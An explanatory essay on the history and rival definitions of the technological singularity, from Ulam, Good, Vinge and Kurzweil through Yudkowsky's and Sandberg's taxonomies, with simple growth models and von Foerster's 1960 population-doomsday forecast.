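# The technological singularity: why it is hard to define, and whether it belongs to science, philosophy, art or religion

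## Where the word came from and what it first meant

The technological singularity, which most writers shorten to "the singularity", is the idea that technical progress, above all in artificial intelligence (AI), will reach a point after which human affairs change beyond recognition or prediction. The idea dates from the middle of the twentieth century. Mathematicians, computer scientists, novelists and philosophers have since disagreed about whether a singularity can happen, when it would happen, and what would count as one. Some expect it around the middle of this century. In July 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said that it was already under way.

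Three terms come up often in the debate. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system about as able as a human being across most mental tasks, though people dispute that definition too. A superintelligence is a system far more able than the best humans at nearly all such tasks. Recursive self-improvement is when an AI system improves itself, or designs a better successor, and the improved system then does the same. Someone may expect AGI and still doubt that it would lead to recursive self-improvement. None of the three terms appears in the oldest text that uses the word "singularity" in this context.

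### The borrowed word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function has no value or grows without limit. A simple example is 1/x. At x = 0.1 it equals 10, at x = 0.001 it equals 1,000, and at x = 0 it has no value, though it has a finite value for every other number.

Mathematicians who work with complex numbers also speak of an essential singularity, near which a function neither settles towards a single number nor simply grows without limit. The standard example is e^(1/z) near z = 0, which grows without limit as z approaches zero from the positive side but shrinks towards zero as z approaches from the negative side. In any neighbourhood of z = 0, however small, the function comes as close as one likes to every complex number.

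Physicists borrowed the word for places where their equations break down in the same way. According to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, the density of matter and the curvature of space-time become infinite at the centre of a black hole, and the theory stops giving usable answers there. That centre is the singularity. The event horizon is a boundary farther out, from behind which no light or other signal can escape. Nothing becomes infinite at the horizon. A traveller falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special on crossing it, but people outside could never learn what happened to her afterwards.

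The singularity is where the theory fails, while the horizon limits what an observer in a certain position can know. Writers on technology have tended to use the word "singularity" to mean the second idea, a limit on what can be known.

### Accelerating technology and the intelligence explosion

The word "singularity" came into discussions of technology through an obituary. John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who created much of game theory and did early work on the theory of computing, died in February 1957. His friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote a long memoir of him for the American Mathematical Society, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). In it, Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in human life that accompany it. He wrote that these seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity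 in the history of the race", after which people could no longer go on living as they do now.

In Ulam's brief account, the cause is the acceleration of technology in general, and the result is the end of human affairs in their familiar form. He does not say what would replace them, when the change would happen or how long it would take. He describes the acceleration as a long process that seems to tend towards the singularity. He does not mention intelligent machines here, which is a little surprising, since von Neumann spent much of his last decade working on computers and automata. Ulam describes that work three pages later but does not connect it to the conversation there.

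It is also uncertain whose word it was, because Ulam summarises the conversation without quotation marks and credits the phrase to neither man. His exact wording also deserves some caution, since Ulam (1957) admitted in a letter to Robert Oppenheimer, then director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, that he had written the first draft "in haste". Still, he was a mathematician writing for mathematicians, and on the next page he uses another term from the same branch of mathematics, saying that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function from a region where it is known into one where it is not, but it cannot carry a function to an essential singularity. If Ulam meant the two images to belong together, which is a guess, then the singularity is the point where the past can no longer be used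 to forecast the future.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician Irving John Good described a comparable upheaval from a different starting point. He called it an "intelligence explosion", not a singularity. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", which is close to what people now call a superintelligence. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

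Good was describing what is now called recursive self-improvement. He also considered an objection from a science-fiction story, that a machine might refuse to design its own replacement, and answered that it could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. But he gave no reason for the word "unquestionably". We could know that a machine can design a better one without knowing how much better the next will be or how long each round will take.

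B. V. Bowden had remarked on British television in 1962 that nobody needs a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good granted that a machine of ordinary human ability, which would now be called AGI, would be uneconomical. But he thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent machine, now called a superintelligence, for double the cost.

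Good expected the explosion to "transform society in an unimaginable way". He opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine, yet he also wrote that it was uncertain whether its value would be positive or negative, and that the human race might become redundant. He thought it more probable than not that the first machine would be built within the twentieth century, but none was. He did not say how long the explosion itself would last.

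Alan Turing expected machines to overtake their makers before Good did. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, quotes Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would before long "outstrip our feeble powers". It dates Good's first description of the intelligence explosion to 1959, six years before he named it.

### Vinge joins the word to the machine

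For a quarter of a century, Ulam's word and Good's argument had little to do with each other. Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematical sciences at San Diego State University and also wrote science fiction, brought them together. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he said he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He then wrote a short opinion column for the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, on his web page.

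In the column, Vinge predicts that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history will then reach "a kind of singularity", a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The comparison mixes two parts of a black hole, since space-time is knotted at the centre, but the horizon makes the black hole impenetrable to an outside observer. Vinge's point is about observers, because he expects the world to pass beyond human understanding. In a later remark quoted by Elon University, he said he chose the name because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

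Ten years later he set the idea out at length for a symposium sponsored by NASA, the American space agency. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, names the cause as the creation by technology of entities with greater than human intelligence, and lists four ways in which it might come about:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a single superhuman entity;
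- links between people and computers so close that one may reasonably count the users as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Only the first of these is AI in the ordinary sense. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence would very likely be much easier than building an artificial one, and he suspected that the internet might bring on the singularity first. People who now use the word to mean runaway AI leave out most of his list.

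He also distinguished "weakly" superhuman minds, which think as people do but much faster, from "strongly" superhuman ones, which are better in kind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. He thought the strong kind was the better guide to the world after the singularity, although hardly anyone could say what such a mind would be like.

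Such minds would speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent minds on ever shorter time scales. Vinge compared the change with the rise of human life on Earth. He called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Unusually for this literature, he also described what people would see if no singularity were coming. Hardware performance curves would begin to flatten in the early 2000s because nobody had managed to automate increasingly complex design work.

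Vinge's definition shifts. The "event" he expects between 2005 and 2030 is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, but a few paragraphs later the "event" he names the singularity seems to be the upheaval that follows. In one place he writes that superhumanity is "the essence of the Singularity", and in another that the essence is the "intellectual runaway". A superhuman mind that found no way to build a better one would be a singularity on the first account but not on the second.

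In 1993 Vinge fairly consistently described the singularity as an event, probably faster than any earlier technical revolution, and wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterwards. He later left its duration more open. In his conference notes, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), he contrasted "soft takeoffs" (slow transitions) with "hard takeoffs" (sudden ones) and asked how long the transition would take.

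### Kurzweil's period

That same year, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a mass readership with *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil (2005) defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. As in Ulam's sentence, the cause is the general acceleration of technology, but Kurzweil formulates it as a "law of accelerating returns" and cites many trend lines in support. His account includes superintelligent machines as well as advances in genetics and nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules.

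Kurzweil also differs from Good and Vinge on what happens to humans. Good wrote that human intelligence would be "left far behind", and Vinge predicted the end of the human era in the first lines of his paper. In Kurzweil's book, subtitled *When Humans Transcend Biology*, people go through the singularity and are enhanced by it. He divides the history of the universe into six epochs. In the fifth, human technology merges with human intelligence, and in the sixth, "The Universe Wakes Up". This scheme fits poorly with the black-hole image, since Kurzweil describes at length what comes after the singularity.

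Kurzweil dates human-level AI to 2029 and the singularity to 2045, and he kept both dates in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. He gives the singularity a year even though he defined it as a period. Vinge had earlier seen "little doubt" that minds above the human level would follow shortly after minds equal to it, but Kurzweil leaves sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity. That gap makes sense only if the word means more than the arrival of a machine cleverer than a person.

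### Who coined it

Popular histories often credit the singularity to one person, but they differ on whom. Danaylov (2012), in *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*, credits Vinge and the *Omni* column, while History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits Good. Each is partly right. Vinge seems to have been the first to print the word with superhuman intelligence as its cause, and Good had published the argument for runaway machine design eighteen years earlier. But there was no single concept for either of them to originate, since Ulam had already used the word with a different cause.

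Vinge saw this clearly. In the 2001 interview he said that von Neumann's notion was "not quite the same thing" as his own: both men foresaw an unknowable situation, but for Vinge the fundamental reason was that technology would create something smarter than human. In the 1993 paper he had gone further and claimed that without superhumanity there would be only "a glut of technical riches". (He also wrote there that von Neumann himself "uses the term singularity", which is more than Ulam's sentence establishes.)

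Others used the word less carefully. By 1989 a character in a Marc Stiegler story in the magazine *Analog* had explained the singularity as the time when technology changes so fast that trying to keep up overwhelms people, without mentioning superior intelligence. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, instead presents "the Singularity" as a later name for Good's intelligence explosion, and cites both Vinge and Kurzweil for that usage. This is close enough for Vinge, but for Kurzweil the intelligence explosion is only one part of a long acceleration. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, which records usage, includes all these senses in its definition, from technological innovation that "radically transforms society" through AI that outpaces human intelligence to "the transition to posthumanity".

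Any claim about the singularity therefore raises two questions. The first is what the word means, including what causes the singularity, what it changes, and whether it is a moment or an age. The second is what kind of idea it is, and the founding texts do not settle this either. They are a memoir of a dead friend, a paper whose author put quotation marks around the word "conclusions" because they were mainly his opinions, a magazine column about the troubles of science-fiction writers, a symposium paper, and a popular book with one chapter on a law of technology and another that discusses "The Singularity as Transcendence". A reader of these texts could take the singularity as a scientific forecast, a philosophical argument, a device of fiction or something close to a faith, and people have taken it in each of those ways.

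## Why the definitions disagree

By 2007 people were using "the singularity" in so many ways that Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an American writer on AI and its risks, sorted the uses into three schools of thought. He gave each school a core claim and a strong claim that goes further. In his view the core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict.

### Three schools

The core claim of the Accelerating Change school, whose best-known member is Kurzweil, is that technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up, which means people are wrong to expect about as much change in the future as they have already lived through. The school's strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so we can forecast with fair precision when AI and other inventions will arrive.

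Vinge's Event Horizon school holds that human brains have produced all technological progress so far, so the future will differ in kind from the present once technology improves on human intelligence. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because knowing what a superhuman mind would do requires being at least as intelligent. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where it would move, you would have to play as well as it did.

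The Intelligence Explosion school goes back to Good, and Yudkowsky counts himself a member. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. According to the strong claim, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If the average were only 0.8, the total would be 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on, which adds up to five improvements, and the process would die out. If the average is one or more, the sum has no limit, and improvement continues until something outside the loop, such as a law of physics, stops it.

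The strong claims cannot all be true. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to forecast the computers of 2099. As Yudkowsky points out, this contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim, because the forecaster is trying to predict what smarter minds will do. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, because minds that think at the speed of transistors would not develop chips at the pace set by human engineers. Those two claims also conflict with each other, though Yudkowsky does not spell this out. Anyone who says that self-improving machines will get smarter until they reach physical limits is predicting what superhuman minds will do.

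### Longer lists

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, collected nine meanings. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, agreed that the main groupings were accelerating change, the intelligence explosion and the prediction horizon (his name for Yudkowsky's event horizon). He also found writers who used the word for:

- self-improving technology, in which better technology lets people develop the next technology faster;
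- the emergence of superintelligence, by whatever route;
- a phase transition to new forms of organisation, for example one in which artificial minds succeed humanity;
- a complexity disaster, in which an ever more interconnected world becomes unstable and reaches a crisis;
- an inflexion point, at which growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down;
- infinite progress, in which the rate of progress in some field becomes infinite at a definite date, though few people, if any, think this plausible.

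Yudkowsky had already considered and rejected the definition of the singularity as an inflexion point, the date when technology advances fastest. He had found it in an old list of questions and answers by the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, and could not see what would follow from it. He wanted theses with premises and conclusions, whereas Sandberg was recording how people used the term, which is probably why Sandberg's list is three times as long.

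Sandberg added that each singularity might be local (one machine or a small group takes off) or global, and that it might unfold at the speed of computers, of hardware development, of human life or of history. Nine meanings, two scopes and four speeds make 72 combinations, although many make little sense. He noticed that even Vinge's 1993 paper uses several meanings. Writers mix these meanings because the events they describe would probably happen at the same time, although they could happen separately.

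For the essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Moor and colleagues (2012) put fifteen questions to economists, biologists, philosophers and others, beginning with what exactly the singularity hypothesis claims. They had found that existing accounts disagreed on whether the superior minds would be machines or enhanced humans, whether the singularity is an event or a period, and whether it is unique. They wrote that this lack of consensus "casts doubt whether the notion of singularity is at all coherent".

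These disagreements differ in kind. Whether the singularity is unique seems to be a question about what the word means. If the industrial revolution was a singularity, we have a past case to learn from. One of the fifteen questions asks whether there could be a singularity in chess or face recognition. In that narrow sense, chess has already had one, with little effect on the rest of life.

The disagreement over machines or enhanced humans seems to be about how the singularity would come about rather than what the word means. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concludes that the singularity is "an ambiguous term" because it stands either for artificial superintelligence, which many people fear, or for the amplification of human intelligence, which many people hope for. But a fire can start from lightning or from a match without the word "fire" having two meanings. Vinge put both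 routes under one definition in 1993, and two people could share that definition while disagreeing about which route is likelier and which is better.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and the observer

The definitions disagree partly because the word "singularity" has several distinct meanings. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* distinguishes a disruption in a particular area of life from Kurzweil's much larger idea of a simultaneous disruption in all of them. Someone who predicts a singularity in finance is therefore claiming much less than someone who predicts the singularity. This ambiguity is the easiest of the difficulties to resolve, because a listener can ask which meaning the speaker intends.

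Even when a speaker says what they mean by the singularity, the definition is still vague. Kurzweil writes that the pace of change will be "so rapid, its impact so deep", but he does not say how rapid or how deep. Others speak of progress faster than humans can follow. No single scientist can follow all of science today, though a large profession working together more or less can. If the pace rose by one per cent a month, there would be no particular month when it became impossible to follow. Many useful words, such as "adult", are vague in this way. Legislators set a legal age for adulthood, but nobody has the authority to set a threshold for the singularity.

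A definition may also depend on other words that nobody has defined. Nearly every account mentions intelligence, but IQ, the usual measure, fails at the point where the singularity would begin. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, so it has no clear meaning for a mind that outperforms everybody, and Eden and colleagues likewise suggest that IQ may become meaningless for superintelligent minds. "Progress" is also unclear, because it can be measured in different ways. The same volume mentions acceleration in computations per dollar, in economic output and in the flow of energy through a system relative to its mass, and one of these could rise sharply while another stayed flat.

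The prediction horizon has its own difficulty, because what people can predict depends on who they are and when they ask. On a mailing list in 1997, a correspondent defined the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) replied, in a post titled *Re: Black Goo*, that such a singularity is "observer-moment relative". It would not occur for him if he found a way to make some meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, even if computing power exploded and change accelerated immensely. He proposed keeping "singularity" for the explosion and calling the limit on prediction "the horizon".

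The black-hole image hides this problem, because an event horizon conceals the same region from everyone who stays outside, while a limit on forecasting moves with the forecaster, like a sailor's horizon. If people can never see more than thirty years ahead, the limit is always thirty years away and nobody reaches it. The limit may also vary between people, since an engineer inside an AI company may see further ahead than a newspaper reader. Vinge specified that the old rules would go "from the human point of view", which leaves open how the same years would look to the superhuman minds.

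Defining the singularity by unpredictability also leaves what happens almost entirely open. Suppose nobody can foresee life after 2045. People might live for a thousand years, die out, or ban computers and return to farming, and each of these futures would fit the definition equally well. The definition describes a gap in the forecaster's knowledge, and that gap may not be total. A weak chess player cannot predict Deep Blue's moves, but he can confidently predict that he will lose. Bostrom worried that the definition would encourage people to think "we can't know anything so let's close our minds off", and he noted that Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, had given a similar warning.

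### One decade, several verdicts

An imagined decade shows how far the definitions diverge. For three years AI improves at its usual pace, while AI systems take over more and more AI research. From the start of the fourth year they do all of it. The pace then climbs steadily to five times the old pace by the end of the sixth year. It stays there for the remaining four years because new ideas have become harder to find. The decade contains about 32 years of progress at the old pace: three before the climb, nine during it and twenty after. By the end, AI systems design AI better than any person can, but at most other work they are about as good as a competent professional.

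| Sense of "singularity" | Does the decade qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Partly | The pace rises only in years four to six. If "progress" means doublings, though, even a steady pace is exponential growth. |
| Kurzweil's period of irreversible transformation | Undecided | The facts given are about AI research and leave open how deeply human life has changed. |
| Prediction horizon | Yes for some people, no for others | A newspaper reader in year one may foresee nothing of year ten. A researcher who expected ideas to become scarce may foresee a good deal. |
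| Vinge's creation of greater-than-human intelligence | Doubtful | The systems surpass people at one kind of work. |
| Intelligence explosion, core claim | Yes | AI systems design better AI systems, which do the same. |
| Intelligence explosion, strong claim | No | The loop stops gaining speed well short of superintelligence. |
| Emergence of superintelligence | No | At most work the systems only match a competent professional. |
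| Phase transition | Arguable | Machines have replaced people as the makers of AI, but perhaps nothing else has a new form. |
| Inflexion point | Too early to tell | The pace is at its highest so far, and nobody knows whether it will fall. |
| Infinite progress | No | Five times the old pace is a finite pace. |

The people giving these verdicts could agree on every fact in the story and still disagree about whether it describes a singularity, so more measurement would not bring them to agree. They would agree more if the story were more extreme. If the machines had become superintelligent within a week and remade the world, most of the people who said no would say yes. If AI research had stalled in year two, hardly anyone would see a singularity in any sense. The choice of definition matters most in moderate cases like this one, and any slow approach to a singularity would have to pass through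 such cases first.

### A family, a contest or a confusion

The meanings of "singularity" may form a family, linked by overlapping similarities rather than by one common feature. Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that board games, ball games and children's games are related in this way, yet people use the word "game" without difficulty. Among the meanings of "singularity", accelerating change and the intelligence explosion both involve growth curves, while the intelligence explosion and the prediction horizon both involve superhuman minds.

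Eden and colleagues thought the definitions shared a common core and were more than a family. They proposed that acceleration and discontinuity are together necessary and sufficient for a manuscript to count as being about a singularity hypothesis. That may be a good rule for editors choosing essays, but it works less well for classifying events. Sandberg describes a "linear singularity" in which machine ability rises by the same amount every year from a very low start. People hardly notice until it passes quickly through the narrow range of human ability and keeps going. This process does not accelerate, so acceleration is not necessary. The two features do not seem sufficient either, since the industrial revolution arguably had both.

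Eden later listed superintelligence as a third feature, explaining that the earlier definition had assumed it. This excludes the industrial revolution but does not help with Sandberg's linear case. "Discontinuity" is also vague enough to cover both a takeoff of a few hours and a change spread over decades. Eden reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no special break, because on a cosmic scale the next step need not be more important than earlier ones. Chaisson and a believer in the singularity could expect the same events and disagree only about how much they matter.

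A second explanation comes from the British philosopher W. B. Gallie, who argues in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that some disputes about the proper use of a word are endless but genuine. He imagines a sport like skittles in which nobody keeps score and "the champions" are whoever plays best. One team relies on speed, another on direction, another on spin, and each team's supporters maintain that theirs are the true champions. The supporters all admire the same game but weight its parts differently. Gallie's real examples include art, democracy and social justice.

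Under Gallie's conditions, the concept must credit some valued achievement. That achievement must be complex, open to rival descriptions, and liable to change in unforeseeable ways as circumstances change. Each party must know that others contest its use of the concept and must have some grasp of their criteria. Gallie adds two conditions to distinguish such a concept from one that is merely confused. All parties must acknowledge the authority of an original example, and their competition must plausibly help to sustain or develop what was good in it.

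The singularity easily meets the middle conditions. It is complex, people describe it in rival ways, and nobody can say in advance what form it might take. It fits the other conditions poorly. Most definitions do not make it an achievement to be proud of, and Vinge expected the end of the human era. There is also no agreed original, as the rival accounts of who coined the term show. *When I say … essentially contested concept* (Bowker, 2026) describes disputes among doctors over the meaning of professionalism, in which the parties rank goods such as autonomy and accountability differently and none of them need be mistaken. Much of the disagreement over the singularity, however, is about facts, such as whether machines will design better machines at an increasing rate, and on such questions some of the parties will turn out to have been wrong.

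Gallie also noticed that disputes over art and democracy continue after someone has pointed out the various meanings, because each side still insists that its own use is the proper one. With the singularity, many people switch to other words instead. AISafety.info, a website that introduces readers to AI risk, reports that people who work on AI alignment no longer use the term much, and it explains several narrower terms. This is closer to a case that Gallie distinguished from his own, in which a confusing term had "cloaked" two or more concepts and people needed only to tell them apart.

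The harshest diagnosis is that the idea is confused and we should drop it. In Gizmodo's *Is it time to give up on the Singularity?*, the novelist Ramez Naam objects to the name, because in mathematics a singularity is a moment of dividing by zero, but he accepts that machines smarter than humans are possible in principle. *Against The Singularity* goes further and argues that the singularity will never arrive, because progress will meet physical limits before it becomes infinitely fast. But hardly anyone expects infinite progress, and Sandberg regrets that the name has led people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

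*Against The Singularity* also makes the more serious complaint that repeated redefinition makes the idea hard to criticize. Someone might argue that AI is already speeding up AI research, so the singularity has begun, and therefore nobody can know what the next decade will bring. The first step uses the core idea of the intelligence explosion, and the last uses the prediction horizon. Neither step is absurd on its own, but the conclusion doesn't follow, and it seems to only because both ideas share the word "singularity". If a critic then attacks the claim of unpredictability, the person may reply that the singularity is really about feedback.

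This is a good reason to be strict about arguments that use the word, but a weaker reason to give it up. Its replacements are becoming ambiguous too, and AISafety.info admits that their meanings overlap and sometimes change. The researcher Paul Christiano, for instance, predicts a "slow takeoff" that would nevertheless end in growth faster than exponential. "FOOM" suggests a machine that rapidly rewrites itself, but its near-synonym, "hard takeoff", does not require recursive self-improvement, according to the site. Part of the trouble seems to be that people are trying to name something that has not happened, using several incomplete theories of how it might.

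The family diagnosis therefore seems the best of the three, as long as nobody treats evidence for one member as evidence for all the others.

### Choosing one meaning

If the senses are related but distinct, a writer can make the term clear by saying which one they mean, so that critics know what to attack. The philosopher David Chalmers does this in the first paragraph of *The Singularity* (2010), where he takes the word to mean the intelligence explosion. Writers on LessWrong, a discussion site where people have long debated AI, mostly use that sense too.

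The repair has limits, since readers bring their own associations. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) preferred the narrower term in *Intelligence Explosion*, but still thought they had to explain first that they were not assuming that Moore's law continues, that faster hardware means faster thought, or that technological trends are exponential. Bostrom, in *Past developments and present capabilities*, the opening chapter of *Superintelligence*, told readers that the book was not about the "miscellaneous notions" that people gather under "the singularity", although seventeen years earlier he had wanted to reserve the word for one of those notions.

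Stating which sense is meant also removes only the ambiguity. Chalmers still needs an account of intelligence, and anyone who means "very fast progress" still has to say how fast. An operational definition, which names the measurement that decides whether the term applies, would go further. One could say, for example, that a singularity has begun when AI systems do all AI research and a named index of AI ability rises five times as fast as it did in a named earlier year. The imagined decade would then qualify at the end of its sixth year, regardless of who was observing it. The threshold is arbitrary, and many people would say it misses what they care about, but the same is true of any definition exact enough to test.

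Not everyone thinks the word needs redefining. In *What the Singularity Actually Means*, Magnus (2026) maintains that it has "a real, specific meaning" and that people have carelessly treated it as a synonym for AGI, superintelligence or any strange future. On this view, the singularity is a claim about humans, whatever the machines turn out to be like. Yudkowsky gives some support to the historical part of the argument by calling Vinge's event horizon the original meaning.

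But Ulam had used the word before Vinge, whose own use shifted. Even if the original meaning were clear, later speakers would not have to keep it, just as "computer" no longer has to mean a person who does sums. A claim about us also has to specify who "we" are, a difficulty Bostrom raised in 1997. Some people think that the singularity must be close because a system has beaten some benchmark. Magnus is more convincing in asking what they are measuring, since they cannot answer until they have chosen a meaning.

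## What mathematical models can and cannot call a singularity

To write the singularity as an equation, one has to choose a meaning, because the equation must specify which quantity grows and how its growth depends on its current level. Some of the senses that Sandberg collected are easy to express mathematically, while others cannot be written as equations.

### How strongly progress feeds on itself

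One short equation covers many of the cases:

dx/dt = k·x^p

Here x is the level of whatever is growing, such as computing power, economic output or a score for machine intelligence, and dx/dt is the speed at which it grows. The number k sets the general pace. The exponent p determines how strongly the speed of growth depends on the level already reached, since doubling x multiplies the speed by 2^p. With p = 2 the speed quadruples, with p = 1 it doubles, and with p = 0.5 it rises by only about 40 per cent. With p = 0 the speed does not depend on x, so x rises by the same amount every year.

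Suppose that x starts at 1, k is 0.1, and time is measured in years. In every case x initially grows at a rate of 10 per cent a year, but its later growth depends on p.

| p | x after 5 years | x after 9 years | x after 50 years | x after 99 years | When x becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 12 | 35 | never |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 148 | about 20,000 | never |
| 1.1 | 1.67 | 2.57 | 1,024 | 10^20 | year 100 |
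| 2 | 2 | 10 | no value | no value | year 10 |

The reason is the relative growth rate, k·x^(p−1), which is a year's growth as a share of the existing amount. When p is 1, the rate does not depend on x and stays at 10 per cent for ever. This is exponential growth, in which x doubles about every seven years. It becomes enormous but is finite on every date.

When p is below 1, relative growth slows as x rises. With p = 0.5, x reaches 36 after a century and is then growing at less than 2 per cent a year, although it still gains more each year than at the start.

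When p is above 1, the relative growth rate rises as x grows. With p = 2, the rate is 10 per cent a year when x is 1 and 100 per cent when x is 10. If x starts at 1, the solution is x = 1/(1 − 0.1t), where t is the time in years. As t approaches 10, the denominator shrinks to zero and x grows without limit. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and they call the point where x becomes infinite a finite-time singularity.

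With these starting values, the curve becomes infinite at time 1/(k(p − 1)) for any p above 1. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) derives the general version. The date is very sensitive to p. It falls in year 50 if p is 1.2 and in year 1,000 if p is 1.01. A researcher who measured p as 1.1, give or take 0.1, could not tell whether the infinity was fifty years away or would never come. Early data would help little, because the curves for p = 1 and p = 1.1 are only about 4 per cent apart after nine years.

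### Why an exponential has no knee

The "knee" of an exponential curve, where growth seems to turn from slow to steep, depends on how the graph is drawn. People who discuss exponential growth, including Kurzweil, often mention it. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, and the graph covers ten years with 1,000 at the top of the vertical axis, the curve stays close to the bottom until about year six or seven and then climbs steeply.

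On a graph of the same quantity over twenty years, with a million at the top, the curve in year ten is at a thousandth of the graph's height. The steep climb in the earlier drawing is now part of the flat stretch, and the knee has moved to year sixteen or seventeen. Every ten-year piece of the curve has the same shape once the vertical scale is adjusted. People plotting their history in year 10 or in year 500 would see it end in a dramatic climb to the present. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, the curve is a straight line and has no knee.

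Exponential growth can still carry a quantity past an important threshold at a particular date, but that date depends on which threshold the forecaster chooses. If the quantity doubles every year, a threshold 1,000 times higher delays the date by about ten years, because ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. If it doubles every two years, the delay is about twenty years.

With hyperbolic growth, by contrast, when p = 2, x passes 1,000 in year 9.99 and a million in year 9.99999, less than four days later. Two people who set the threshold for a singularity at these two values, a thousandfold apart, would therefore nearly agree on its date. This makes a finite-time singularity attractive as a definition and explains why some writers insist on including infinity in theirs even though they do not expect anything to become infinite.

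Sandberg's inflexion point also has an exact mathematical form. If growth follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling, x gains most per year when it reaches half the ceiling. With k = 0.1, that happens in year 69 for a ceiling of 1,000 and in year 138 for a ceiling of a million. But nobody can tell early on where the ceiling is. In year 30, the curve with the lower ceiling stands at 19.7 and an unlimited exponential at 20.1, a gap too small for most real measurements to detect.

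### Friday 13 November 2026

The best-known forecast of a finite-time singularity was about human population. In November 1960, *Science* published a paper by Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They calculated that the population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

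Animals in a confined space usually compete, so crowding slows population growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply for a while and then level off. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people might differ because they can communicate and form coalitions against the hazards of nature. *News just in* (Hart, 2026) makes the same contrast with bacteria, which double at regular intervals in ideal conditions but cannot think. If a larger population is better at keeping its members alive, its relative growth rate should rise with its size, which means p is above 1.

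They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for the curve that fitted best. It was

N = 179,000,000,000 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. This corresponds to a p of almost exactly 2, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, writes the model in that form. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was about 7 per cent. The decimal .87 lands in the middle of November, though the authors gave the date a margin of five and a half years either way, so the choice of a Friday the thirteenth was partly showmanship.

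The formula gives about 27 billion people for the start of 2020. *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (Newkey-Burden, 2026) reports the forecast for that year as over 25 billion. The actual population was a little under 8 billion, and by 2026 it had reached about 8.3 billion, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026).

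The fit failed because the growth rate stopped rising with the population. In the Slovenian news report *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, the mathematician and biologist Joel Cohen says that von Foerster's picture was right at the very moment it stopped being right. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that population growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out, and that the global birth rate is now about half what it was in 1960.

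*End of the world in 2026?*, an online demonstration of the model, blames the model's error on the lack of any limit on resources. Limited resources are a sensible objection to an infinite population, but they do not explain the actual slowdown in growth very well. ČT24's *V pátek skončí svět, spočítali v 60. letech vědci v Science*, a Czech television report, attributes the slowdown to family planning, women's education, contraception, the move to cities and lower child mortality. Most of these changed how many children people wanted or helped them avoid having more. The equation used a single number to summarise two thousand years of human reproductive behaviour, which was about to change.

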